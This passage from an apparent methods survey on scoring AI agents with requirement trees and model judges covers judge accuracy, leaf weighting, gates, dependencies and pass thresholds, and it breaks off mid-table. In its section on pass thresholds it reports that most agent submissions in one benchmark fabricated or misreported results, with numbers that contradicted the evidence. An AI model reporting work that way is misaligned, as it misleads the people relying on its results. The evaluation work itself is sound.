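The penetration-testing judge agreed less closely with human graders. Caldwell and colleagues ran 13 models on three trajectories, five times each, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. The experts had also helped write the requirements. Those of similar skill gave identical verdicts when they graded the same trajectory, unlike the graders on DevAI. The experts' shared professional background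 may partly explain their agreement.

The judge o3-mini had an F1 of 0.43, which is worse than random. The same model reached 0.83 in JudgeEval, but there it read files that SimpleJudge had selected, while here it had to search a long trajectory with tools. A judge model's results on one benchmark are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

A model can also judge one kind of requirement well and another badly within the same tree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.86 on whether the agent achieved its goals but 0.50 on operational security, such as avoiding unnecessary traces. GPT-4.1 had a lower overall F1 of 0.79 but reached 0.88 on operational security. With only three trajectories, some of these differences may be due to chance, but an evaluator who looks only at the overall F1 would miss them.

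Reading the disagreements was probably more useful than counting them. One requirement prohibited brute-force password guessing against a live system, but some judges failed an agent for cracking password hashes, which security professionals treat as a different activity. Another requirement prohibited repeating scans, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent for scanning too little. A separate leaf already covered thoroughness, so the agent lost credit twice.

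More specific wording fixed these errors and raised the F1. But if the evaluators rewrote the requirements after seeing the judge's mistakes on the same trajectories, the higher F1 doesn't show that the new wording works in general. They would need to test it on new trajectories.

### Planting faults instead of asking people

A human reference can't reveal faults that the human graders miss. One solution is to plant known faults in good work, as Mohammadi did with the simulated support desk. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) did this for research agents, which search for information and write reports with sources. A language model made small, plausible changes to the agents' trajectories and reports, each introducing one fault, such as a misread tool result. Two trained annotators checked that each fault was present in the changed version and absent from the original. The finished set contains 140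 reasoning faults, 132 tool-use faults and 200 faults in the final reports.

The judges scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a failure.

| Type of fault | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Some models did far worse, and Qwen3-32B detected none of the reasoning faults. A judge scoring at random on a fine scale would succeed about half the time, so a result near zero means that the judge almost always gave both versions the same score, either because it missed the difference or because it did not deduct a point for it.

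These judges had a different task from those in the studies that reported 96% accuracy, which may explain why the results differ so much. They scored the general quality of the work and were not asked about the particular fault. One wrong step in a long trajectory may not change a coarse overall score, even if the judge detects it.

Poeltl and colleagues also planted faults, and their judge caught nearly all of them. For each of the 109 criteria that the judge grades, they prepared one workbook that met it and one that clearly violated it, and ran the judge on each three times. The judge missed the violation in 11 of 327 verdicts on the faulty workbooks (3.4%) and wrongly flagged a violation in one of 327 verdicts on the clean ones. It probably did much better than the judge in the other study because it was asked specifically about the criterion that the researchers had broken. The newer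 judge model and more obvious faults may also have helped.

The comparison supports leaf-by-leaf grading, and *Time to REFLECT* likewise found detailed judging more effective than holistic scoring. But leaf-by-leaf grading can't catch a fault that no leaf covers.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones agents produce. The spreadsheet judge missed 3.4% of planted violations but 11.1% of violations in real workbooks. Evaluators therefore need both planted faults, to find criteria that the judge can't apply, and labelled submissions, to estimate how often it errs in practice.

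### Which results can be compared

The table puts the studies side by side. It shows the best or main judge in each.

| Study | What the judge graded | Sample | Result | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuge and colleagues | AI development projects | 365 requirements for each of three agents | Alignment 83.9% to 92.1% | Consensus of three experts after debate |
| Starace and colleagues | Paper replications | Five partial replications | F1 0.83 (o3-mini) | Leaves graded by hand |
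| *Mind2Web 2* | Answers with web sources | 720 leaves from 15 tasks | Alignment 95.1%; 99.0% after review | One evaluator; review of disagreements only |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Financial spreadsheets | 1,152 verdicts on 12 workbooks | Accuracy 96.4%; F1 90.4% for violations | Experts |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Files and working procedure | 941 verdicts on one agent's work | Kappa 0.90 to 0.91 | Human judgements |
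| Fu and colleagues | Python projects with supplied tests | 513 and 605 items | Exact match 91.8% and 92.7% on three levels | Two annotators and an inspector |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Penetration-test trajectories | Three trajectories, five runs each | F1 0.83 | Experts who helped write the requirements |
| *Time to REFLECT* | Research trajectories and reports | 472 pairs | 45.7% to 54.5% success | Planted faults |

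Comparisons between judges are safest within a single study, because all the judges graded the same work against the same reference. The agent judge for DevAI is clearly better than the plain one, and o3-mini is clearly better than GPT-4o at judging replications.

Kappa is the most useful measure for comparing studies because it accounts for the share of requirements met. The published rates for the spreadsheet judge imply a kappa of about 0.88, close to the 0.90 in *SkillForgeBench*. The values for the DevAI agent judge range from 0.68 to 0.80. This suggests that judges have improved since 2024, but the newer benchmarks may simply have clearer requirements, which kappa can't correct for.

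The F1 scores are harder to compare. Replications and penetration tests both score 0.83, but this is a coincidence, as the scores come from different models and very different evidence. The 90.4% for spreadsheets measures how well the judge finds violations, so it isn't directly comparable to an F1 for passes. The success rates in *Time to REFLECT* measure something different and don't belong in a ranking with the others.

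Researchers sometimes compare agreement rates measured on different tasks. Fu and colleagues compare their judge's agreement rate of over 90% with 83% for PaperBench's judge, although theirs can usually run a test and PaperBench's has to read unfamiliar code. *Mind2Web 2* compares its 99% with rates below 90% for judges of simpler web tasks, but only the 99% reflects a review that removed most of the apparent errors. To find out which of two judges is better, an evaluator has to run both on the same labelled leaves. Starace and colleagues released JudgeEval so that others could test new judges this way.

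## Setting the weights

Two evaluators can agree on every verdict and still report different scores if they weight the leaves differently. In a large tree, it is hard to tell from the individual weights how much each leaf affects the score.

### From sibling weights to effective weights

A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent's score = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

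Here s₁ is the score of the first child, w₁ is its sibling weight, and so on.

The rule also determines each leaf's effective weight, which is its share of the final score. At each step on the path from the root to the leaf, divide the node's sibling weight by the total weight of all the children of that parent. The product of these fractions is the effective weight. In the invented tree from the first section, the three branches have weights 3, 1 and 2, which gives:

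- **A leaf for implementing the method:** 3/6 × 1/4 = 12.5%
- **A leaf for running an experiment:** 1/6 × 1/16 = 1.04%
- **The leaf for matching the result:** 2/6 × 1/1 = 33.3%

The effective weights of all 21 leaves add up to 100%, and the final score is the total weight of the leaves that pass. The agent passed three method leaves and eight experiment leaves, so it scored 3 × 12.5% + 8 × 1.04% = 45.8%.

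The result leaf counts as much as 32 experiment leaves, although its branch has only twice the weight of theirs. Weights from different parts of a tree therefore can't be compared directly. For example, a rubric from *SLR-Eval*, the software specification benchmark, has 70 leaves with weights from 1 to 3. One leaf about a waiting timeout has the maximum weight of 3, out of a total of 9 for it and its siblings. But its parent has 2 of the 10 points at the next level up, and the branch above that has 2 of the 10 at the top. The leaf's effective weight is 3/9 × 2/10 × 2/10 = 1.3%, slightly less than the average leaf's 1.4%.

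Splitting a branch into more leaves doesn't change its share of the score. If the writer of the invented tree had listed 32 experiments instead of 16, each leaf would count for 0.52% of the score, but the branch would still count for one sixth. In a flat list of equally weighted leaves, the experiments' share would rise from 76% to 86% just because the writer went into more detail.

This only works if the new leaves go below the requirement they came from. Suppose the writer splits one of the four method leaves in two. If the old leaf becomes a parent with two children, each new leaf carries 6.25% and the other three keep their 12.5%. If the writer instead puts both new leaves next to the other three with the same weight, each of the five carries 10%, and the split requirement counts for 20% of the score.

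A leaf also can't count for more of the total score than its branch does. In an earlier example, a worthless submission scored 90% although it failed the leaf that prohibits training on the test examples. Giving that leaf as much weight as the other four method leaves together would lower the score only to 75%. No weight on that leaf could bring the score below 50%, because the other two branches account for half of the total. To lower it further, the writers would have to change the weights higher up the tree or use a gate, a requirement whose failure sets its parent's score to zero.

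### The same verdicts with other weights

Suppose a second agent attempts the same paper. It implements the whole method but finishes only two of the 16 experiments and doesn't match the result. The table shows both agents' scores, calculated in three ways.

| Weights | Method leaf | Experiment leaf | Result leaf | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the writer chose them | 12.5% | 1.04% | 33.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
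| Siblings equal at each level | 8.3% | 2.1% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| All leaves equal | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 28.6% |

The second agent wins with the chosen weights and loses with the other two sets. Equal weights are also a choice. If all leaves have equal weight, the experiments dominate because there are 16 of them. If siblings have equal weight, the single result leaf counts as much as all 16 experiments together.

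Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each passes some leaves that the other fails. If one agent passes every leaf that the other passes and at least one more, it scores higher with any positive weights.

### Large and small papers in PaperBench

The same choice comes up when evaluators combine scores from several tasks. PaperBench's largest tree has 1,963 of the benchmark's 8,316 leaves, while the smallest has 69. If all leaves counted equally, the largest tree would account for 24% of the benchmark score and the smallest for 0.8%. Starace and colleagues instead score each paper separately and average the 20 scores, so each paper accounts for 5%.

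This may make little difference to an agent's average score. In one setup, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4%, and weighting its paper scores by the number of leaves would give 24.1%. But when one paper has a large weight, a single bad run affects the benchmark score more. In its three attempts at the physics paper, o1 scored 21.4%, 0% and 28.9%. Scoring 0% instead of the average of the other two attempts lowers the benchmark score by 1.3 points if the paper counts for 5%, and by 5.9 points if it counts for 24%.

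Averaging by paper makes an average leaf in the smallest tree worth 28 times as much as one in the largest. That seems acceptable, since there is no evidence that replicating the physics paper is 28 times as important as replicating the paper with the smallest tree.

### How much of a PaperBench score comes from code

Starace and colleagues also report scores by leaf type. The table shows some of these 2025 results, all from models that were old by late 2026.

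| Who attempted the replication | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| People, best of three attempts on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Code supplied at least 18.5 of the 21.0 percentage points in Claude's score. Each group of leaves adds its average score multiplied by its share of the weight, so it can't add more than its average. Execution and Result Match leaves together therefore added at most 2.5 points.

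The table also gives a rough estimate of the weights. The overall scores of Claude and o1 imply that Code Development leaves have somewhat more than half of the weight in a typical tree, although they are only 44% of the leaves.

The same work by Claude would have scored 12.6% instead of 21.0% if the three types had equal weight, and 0.7% if only results counted. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 35.4% is the relevant score for someone who wants to know whether an agent can write research code, and the 0.7% is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether it can confirm a paper's findings. The 21.0% is useful mainly for following progress, which is why Starace and colleagues included credit for code.

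The models' ranking is more stable. Claude was far ahead of o1 on code but behind it on Execution leaves. With results left out, o1 would overtake Claude only if Execution leaves had about 80% of the weight.

PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version, in effect gives all the weight to the code leaves. o1 scored 43.4% on it, almost exactly what it scored on the code leaves of the full benchmark. If the full score consists mostly of code, the weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions (0.48) is surprising. One likely reason, if the two versions used separate attempts, is that o1's attempts at the same paper vary so much. Even two runs of the same version might not correlate very well. The share of weight on code probably also differs between trees. The correlation is for o1 alone and could be higher or lower for other models.

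### Who chooses the weights

In PaperBench, people set every weight by hand, with help from the papers' authors. A node's weight reflects how important it is compared with its siblings, regardless of how hard it is to implement. An agent therefore benefits from starting with the parts that matter most to the paper, although it can't see the weights. If the weights reflected difficulty instead, an agent could earn a lot of credit for a laborious experiment in an appendix.

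Setting weights by hand takes experts' time, and two experts might not agree. Other projects use models or fixed rules instead.

**Models that vote.** In *SLR-Eval*, three models from different companies each compare sibling nodes, working from the bottom of the tree upwards, and give every node a weight of 1, 2 or 3 with a written reason. They see the whole tree, the software proposal and the experts' discussion of it. The majority decides, and researchers inspect all the weights and break ties. All three models agreed on 48.4% of the 2,481 nodes, compared with the 11% expected if they had picked weights at random. Exactly two agreed on 50.3%, and all three differed on the remaining 32 nodes. About half of the weights therefore depended on which models took part. This can matter within a branch, because raising one of four siblings from 2 to 3 while the others stay at 2 increases its share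 of the branch from 25% to 33%.

**Equal shares.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing weights in RubricsTree, which grades assistants that answer questions about a user's health. Each parent's weight is divided equally among its children, so a leaf's weight depends only on how many siblings it has and how many its ancestors have. The researchers chose this rule to keep people's biases out of the weights. Whoever designs the tree can still introduce those biases, because splitting a topic into more subtopics makes each subtopic count less. RubricsTree's verdicts agreed well with those of six experts, but this isn't evidence for equal weights, because the system it was compared with also used different criteria.

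RubricsTree has over 100 leaves, and most are irrelevant to any given question, so a model selects the relevant ones. The score is a weighted average over those, which means the same leaf can count for much more in one answer than in another. In the invented tree with equal siblings, leaving out the experiment branch would raise the result leaf's share of the score from 33% to 50%.

**Fixed shares for categories.** The financial spreadsheet benchmark MBABench-2.0 instead keeps each category's share of the score the same in every task. Poeltl and colleagues sort its 129 criteria into 12 categories and four levels of importance, from "ultra important" to "not absolutely crucial". Between 105 and 126 of the criteria apply to a given task. If some criteria in a category don't apply, the others in that category count for more, and the rest of the score isn't affected. This makes scores easier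 to compare across tasks.

The scores are still hard to interpret, however, because many of the criteria concern structure and format. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, scores averaged 90.1 at the highest level of reasoning effort and 86.9 at the lowest. On a scale where the unchanged workbook gets 0 and a perfect one 100, these would be about 80 and 74. Evaluators can find this baseline by grading an empty or unchanged submission before they publish any scores.

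**Weights fitted to data.** If experts have given overall judgements of some of the work, an evaluator can derive weights from those judgements. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) usually bases half of the score on automatic checks and half on ratings of the reasoning. As an alternative, it weighted each component by its correlation with a decision to accept or reject the report. These correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, so the six weights were fairly even, between 0.11 and 0.21. Fitting is riskier with hundreds of leaves and few graded submissions, because chance patterns can then determine the weights. Dev and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their fitted weights in the RAND comparison of grading methods.

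### Testing whether the weights make sense

Aich and colleagues treat weights as claims about importance that an evaluator can test. In their first test, the evaluator asks a panel which criteria are essential and checks whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order. A correlation near 1 means the two orders agree, and a negative correlation means the rubric gives more credit for the less essential criteria.

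The second test calculates how much of the full score a response would keep if it failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight. In a rubric with five equally weighted criteria, it would keep 80%. If it kept 98%, the criterion's low weight would clearly conflict with the panel's judgment that it is essential.

This test is less useful for large trees. A single leaf in the largest PaperBench tree carries 0.05% of that paper's score on average, so a submission could fail an essential leaf and keep more than 99.9% of the score even if the weights are reasonable. Testing whole branches would make more sense for such trees. In the invented tree, an agent that implements the method and matches the result but fails every experiment leaf would keep 83% of the score. An expert can more easily judge whether that seems too generous than whether a single leaf should be worth 1.04%.

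The first test works better for effective weights than for sibling weights. The timeout leaf in *SLR-Eval* has the highest possible sibling weight, but its effective weight is slightly below the average leaf's. If an expert panel considered it one of the most important points in the proposal, the problem would be in the weights of the nodes above it.

### An experiment where tree weights did not help

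Qian and colleagues compared trees with flat lists by keeping the leaves and verdicts the same and changing only how they combined the verdicts. For the flat list, a model rated each leaf's importance from 1 to 5, and the leaf's share was its rating divided by the sum of all ratings. They also tried both versions with a weighting scheme from earlier research. The table shows how often the higher-scoring response in a pair was the better one.

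| Combination | Verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Verdicts from Llama3.1-405B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat list with the additional weighting | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree with the additional weighting | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The tree was slightly less accurate than the flat list with both judges, and the extra weighting made little difference. So in their own system, the researchers used a tree to find criteria but rated the importance of each leaf directly.

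This is a reason to doubt that a tree's weights improve comparisons between two responses. But the flat list was weighted too, so the experiment doesn't show that weights are unnecessary. The rubrics were also far smaller than PaperBench's. A model can rate a dozen criteria on one scale without much trouble. With 1,963 leaves, it would be hard to keep the ratings consistent, and the many leaves for similar experiments would add up to a very large share of the total weight.

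The experiment also doesn't show whether weights change the scores, because picking the better of two responses depends only on which score is higher. If one set of weights gives two responses 46% and 29% and another gives them 70% and 35%, the same response wins with both sets, and they are equally accurate on this measure. But an evaluator who required at least 60% would accept the first response only with the second set.

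### What happens when evaluators reweight published results

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how much their results depend on the weights. These tests take little compute because evaluators can reuse the saved verdicts. *ReFigBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, rescored 10,000 slides with 12 sets of weights without calling the judge again.

*CogArena* (2026) reports a similar test for agents that take part in behavioural experiments, and *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports one for agents that do investment-banking work. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research reports with two tiers of criteria, called consensus and differentiating. The table compares each new ranking of the agents with the original.

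| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | All leaves equal, or siblings equal | Correlation 0.993 and 0.998 |
| *ReFigBench* | 12 sets of weights for five qualities | Correlation never below 0.95 |
| *CogArena* | Three other sets of weights, one of which kept only one of the three components | No change |
| *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* | Four other sets of weights | No change |
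| *BankerToolBench* | Three other scales in place of 1, 3, 5 and 10; each category tripled in turn | Fairly stable |
| *RubricAtlas*, both tiers kept | Five other weightings of the tiers | Kendall's τ from 0.73 to 0.96 |
| *RubricAtlas*, one tier kept | Consensus only, or differentiating only | Kendall's τ 0.60 and 0.87 |

Kendall's τ is a stricter measure than the correlations in the first two rows. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, and a value of 0.60 means they order 20% of all pairs of agents differently.

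In most of these tests, the choice of weights hardly affected the ranking. This is probably mainly because stronger agents tend to do better on most requirements, so they stay ahead whichever ones count more. Scores can also be very far apart, as in *SLR-Eval*, where they range from 0.043 to 0.447, so most pairs would keep their order even if the scores moved a little. But a small change in the weights could reverse the order of agents with close scores, such as two models in *BankerToolBench* that scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

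*RubricAtlas* shows that rankings can also change considerably. Giving the consensus criteria twice the weight of the differentiating ones reduced τ to 0.73, and keeping only the consensus criteria put GLM first instead of Claude. Removing a whole group of criteria is a much bigger change than adjusting the weights, because the score no longer measures something it was supposed to measure. PaperBench Code-Dev makes the same kind of change.

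The choice of which work to include in the average can matter even more. In *CogArena*, one Qwen model scored 26.4 across all sessions but 48.3 across only those where the researchers could measure the behaviour of interest. The choice discussed earlier, between leaving out undecided leaves and giving them no credit, has the same kind of effect.

Most of these tests concern rankings, but scores can change even when the ranking doesn't. If the evaluators move weight from one group of requirements to another, an agent's score changes by the share of the total weight they move times the difference between its scores on the two groups. In the consulting benchmark, no agent's average changed by as much as 1.5 points, which suggests that each agent did about as well on the automatic checks as on the ratings. The difference is much larger in PaperBench, where Claude scored 35.4% on code and 0.7%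 on results. Moving a quarter of the total weight from code to results would lower its score from 21.0% to about 12.3%.

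## Using gates, dependencies and pass thresholds

A weighted average lets success on some requirements make up for failure on others. That is reasonable when the parts of the work are useful separately, but sometimes one failure makes the rest useless. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues' financial spreadsheet benchmark, correct final figures count for 10.36% of the score. A workbook that gets a company's value wrong but meets every other criterion would still score almost 90 out of 100.

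Other rules for combining verdicts can prevent this, and most of them use the same leaf verdicts as the average.

### Counting a requirement only if its prerequisites are met

Zhuge and colleagues report DevAI results both with and without the dependencies between requirements. The independent count includes every requirement the agent met. The dependent count includes a requirement only if the agent also met everything it depends on. A task counts as solved only if the agent met all of its requirements. The table shows the results according to the human graders' consensus.

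| Agent | Requirements met, independent | Requirements met, dependent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.13% | 6.55% | 0 of 55 |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.80% | 28.96% | 1 of 55 |
| OpenHands | 42.89% | 28.68% | 1 of 55 |

GPT-Pilot and OpenHands lose about a third of their credit, and MetaGPT loses 70%. MetaGPT saved an average of 4.42 files per task, but few of them contained code. Early requirements often ask for code in a particular file, so MetaGPT may have failed many of these and then lost credit for results it did save.

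The dependent count differs from the independent one only when an agent meets a requirement without meeting all its prerequisites. A step that can't work without its prerequisite fails under both counts. The dependency rule matters more when a step appears to succeed despite faulty earlier work.

In the invented tree from the first section, suppose the method leaf that the agent failed is the one for building the model, and that six of the eight experiments that ran used this model. The programs finished, so the judge was right to pass the leaves for running them, but the experiments tested the wrong model. If the failed leaf is a prerequisite for those six, only two of the 16 experiment leaves count, and the score falls from 45.8% to

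(3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 39.6%.

The loss is small because the experiments have only a sixth of the weight. In a plain count like DevAI's, the score for the same verdicts would fall from 11 of 21 (52.4%) to 5 of 21 (23.8%).

Dependencies can also show where an agent's errors come from. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of data engineering and analysis, had agents build pipelines in which each table uses earlier ones. A program compares the tables with correct versions and calculates two scores. For the component score, it gives each step correct inputs, so earlier mistakes can't affect the result. For the cascading score, each step uses the agent's own earlier tables, and a table counts only if everything it depends on is also right. GPT-5's component score was 61.98 and its cascading score was 30.79, so about half of its component score came from steps that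 would not have worked in its own pipeline.

DevAI's independent count separates these two kinds of error less well, because the judge sees each step as the agent left it, including any damage from earlier steps.

Dependencies suit work where each step uses another step's output, as long as the links are accurate. If a link is too strict, like the one between image resolution and the hidden word in DevAI's Task 51, an agent loses credit for work it did correctly.

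### Letting one failure cancel the rest

A gate can also remove credit for work that doesn't depend on it. In *Mind2Web 2*, the benchmark of web search tasks, every node is either critical or non-critical, and a parent's score depends on its children as follows:

- If any critical child scores less than 1, the parent scores 0.
- If all critical children score 1, the parent's score is the plain average of the non-critical children.
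- If all the children are critical and all score 1, the parent scores 1.

The researchers call this rule "gate-then-average". In a task that asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, only the budget is critical. An agent that stays within the budget and finds four suitable pieces would score 0.8 on the furniture. But the checks on each piece are all critical, because a wardrobe that meets only most of the user's conditions is usually useless. The researchers allow partial credit only when partial work would help the user.

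How strictly to award partial credit is a matter of judgement. A reviewer who read 15 of the trees agreed with all of them overall, but suggested changing how strict two of them were.

*Mind2Web 2* has no sibling weights, so with no gates the invented tree's score is

(0.75 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 41.7%.

If "Method implemented" is critical, the score is 0, because the agent passed only three of the four method leaves and partial credit within a critical branch doesn't count toward the parent's score.

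A critical node also adds nothing to the score when it passes. The second agent from the section on weights implemented the whole method but finished only two of the 16 experiments and didn't match the result. If the method were a gate, this agent would score (0.125 + 0) / 2 = 6.3%, compared with 37.5% with no gates. Giving no credit for a pass makes sense for a budget, since an agent that finds no furniture also stays within it, but it makes less sense when implementing the method is most of the work.

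*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, avoids this problem by setting the score to 0 if any mandatory requirement fails and otherwise leaving the weighted score unchanged. Mandatory requirements keep their own weight. With this rule and the original sibling weights, the first agent would still score 0, but the second would keep its 52.1%.

A gate's effect also depends on its position in the tree. In an earlier example, a worthless submission scored 90% despite failing the leaf that prohibits training on the test examples. If that leaf is critical, the method node scores 0, but the submission still gets 50% from the other two branches. To bring the total score to 0, the writers would have to make the method node critical as well, or put the critical leaf directly under the root.

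Some nodes in *Mind2Web 2* are also *sequential*, so when one child fails, the later ones score zero. For example, if the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the address is no use if the agent found the wrong paper. This is a simple dependency, limited to siblings in a fixed order. It also reduces the work of grading, because the judge can skip the later checks. The researchers turned skipping off when they compared the judge with a person, so that every leaf had a verdict.

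*Mind2Web 2* reports two results. Partial completion is the average score at the root, and the success rate is the share of tasks with a perfect score. These are some of the results from 2025:

| Who did the tasks | Partial completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 0.18 |
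| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The first two systems have the same partial completion, but the second solved nearly twice as many tasks. Perplexity's system scores higher than Grok's on one measure and lower on the other, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI's system reached 68% of the human level on partial completion but only 52% on success. People averaged about 0.54 on the tasks they didn't solve, while OpenAI's system averaged 0.36 on the tasks it didn't solve ((0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28)). The comparison is rough because people attempted only 30 of the tasks.

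### Limiting the penalty

A gate can give nearly finished work the same score as no work at all. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of changes to large codebases, therefore uses two levels of severity. A failed gate sets the score to 0, while a failed *blocker* only caps it, for example at 0.60. Automatic tests decide most of the benchmark's criteria, but the same rule would work with a judge's verdicts.

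A cap affects only scores above it. If the method node in the invented tree were a blocker with a cap of 60%, the first agent would keep its 45.8%, while the submission that trained on the test examples would fall from 90% to 60%.

Gates in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* carry no weight, so they suit conditions that an agent can meet by doing nothing, such as leaving the codebase's existing tests untouched. If such a condition carried weight, the unchanged codebase would earn credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues prevent this by checking that every weighted criterion fails on the unchanged code.

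Several other benchmarks use variations on these rules:

- *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting failures in agents' trajectories, limits the weighted average to the lowest score among the critical checks. If the method node is critical, a submission that scores 0.2 on it and 1 on everything else gets 20% instead of 60%. But the submission that trained on the test examples would still get 80%, because it passed four of the five method leaves.
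- In *PPT-Eval* (2026), where agents edit presentations, critical requirements earn proportional credit and non-critical failures subtract a limited penalty. An agent that added the right circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place received some credit. In *Mind2Web 2*, the roles are reversed, since the credit comes from the non-critical nodes whenever there are any.
- *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional projects with several stages, combines gates and dependencies with negative weights, which deduct credit when a particular failure occurs.

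### Requiring all or most of the leaves

A pass threshold turns the verdicts into a single yes or no. In *Into the Unknown*, where agents write follow-up papers to existing research, Lee and colleagues sort the requirements into three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the work is free of fabrication and claims that nobody can verify.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records are complete enough to grade.
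- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for a successful follow-up.

A submission is valid only if it passes every requirement in all three. The task description states all the conditions, so agents know what they have to do.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common integrity problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions) and reported numbers that contradicted the evidence (85).

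Lee and colleagues also tried a milder rule, under which a submission meets a condition if it satisfies at least 90% of the condition's requirements. The table shows how many submissions met each condition, first under the strict rule and then under the 90% rule.

| Agent | Submissions | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
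| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| The other six agents | 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

The largest change is in completeness, where GPT-6 Astra rises from 7% to 53%. Many of its submissions were apparently missing only a few required items. The other six agents stay at zero on integrity, so their failures there were not narrow.

The researchers give the combined result for all three conditions only under the strict rule, but the table sets an upper limit on it under the 90% rule. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's submissions met the sufficiency condition, so at most four could be valid. By the same reasoning, the limit is three for Claude Opus 5.5, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the others, so at most eight of the 135 submissions could be valid.

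How strict a 90% pass threshold is depends on how finely the writers split the requirements. With ten equally weighted leaves, it allows one failure, but with nine it allows none. Requiring every leaf to pass avoids this problem, provided that the children of each node together cover exactly what the node requires. It also makes the weights irrelevant to whether the agent passes.

The 90% rule also treats all leaves alike. The submission that trained on the test examples passes 21 of its 22 leaves (95%), so it would pass if the rule applied to the whole tree. It would fail if the rule applied to each branch, because it passes only 80% of the method leaves. But even then, a branch with ten or more leaves could pass despite one serious failure. The strict rule therefore suits integrity, where a single invented result can make a paper worthless. It seems harsher for completeness, which can require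 records such as a training log for every run.

### Allowing more failures on minor requirements

Poeltl and colleagues set a separate limit for each level of importance in MBABench-2.0. The final figures must always be right. Beyond that, a workbook can have:

- one violation among the "ultra important" criteria
- two among the "highly important" ones
- three among the "important" ones
- two among those that are "not absolutely crucial"

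Poeltl and colleagues chose these limits partly because the judge sometimes flags a criterion that the workbook meets. If this happens for 1.82% of such criteria and the errors are independent, a perfect workbook has a 94.6% chance of passing. If no violations were allowed, the chance would be about 13.5%. The rule can let through workbooks with real faults, especially since the judge misses some violations, so the researchers regard the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

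The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks. One of the harder tasks asks for a daily financial model covering ten years. Only Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product answered all 130 questions about it correctly, but it still failed the task because its workbook violated two "ultra important" criteria: the dates were fixed, and the workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially. The workbook might have satisfied someone who needed the figures only once, but it would not have satisfied an analyst who had to update it every month.

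### Accepting more than one solution

All of these rules can be unfair if the tree recognises only one way of doing the work. This problem is common in data analysis, where analysts can answer the same question with different methods. For many sub-requirements in *DAComp*'s analysis tasks, Lei and colleagues therefore list several *solution paths*, each with its own leaves. The judge chooses the path that best matches the agent's approach and grades only that path's leaves. The average task has 5.7 sub-requirements and 12.7 paths.

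In one task, an agent assesses how strongly a company is represented in different regions and markets. It can measure this by share of sales or share of orders. The sales path is worth four points: one for defining and calculating the measure, two for figures that match reference values, and one for drawing at least three valid conclusions. If the agent uses orders, the judge ignores these leaves and uses those on the orders path.

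In the invented tree, suppose the agent failed one method leaf only because it used a different but equally valid training procedure. If the method node had a second path for that procedure and the agent passed every leaf on that path, the node would score 1 and the whole submission would score 58.3%.

Each path has to be a different method. Lei and colleagues don't count a shortened version of a method as a separate path, because an incomplete analysis could then get full credit. They also checked their lists of paths against answers from five language models and found that the lists covered every approach those models used. Other agents might still find new approaches.

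When an agent uses an unlisted method, the judge has to decide whether the method suits the question, whether the agent carried it out correctly, and whether the conclusions follow. This is fairer than failing the agent automatically, but it requires the kind of broad judgment that requirement trees are supposed to avoid.

Solution paths are probably less useful for replications, where the aim is to follow a particular paper's method.

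### Choosing a rule

The table compares the main rules on three submissions to the invented task. The third is the one that trained on the test examples, and it is graded with the additional leaf that prohibits this. Under the dependency rule, all of that submission's experiments and its result depend on the additional leaf.

| Rule | First agent | Second agent | Trained on test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
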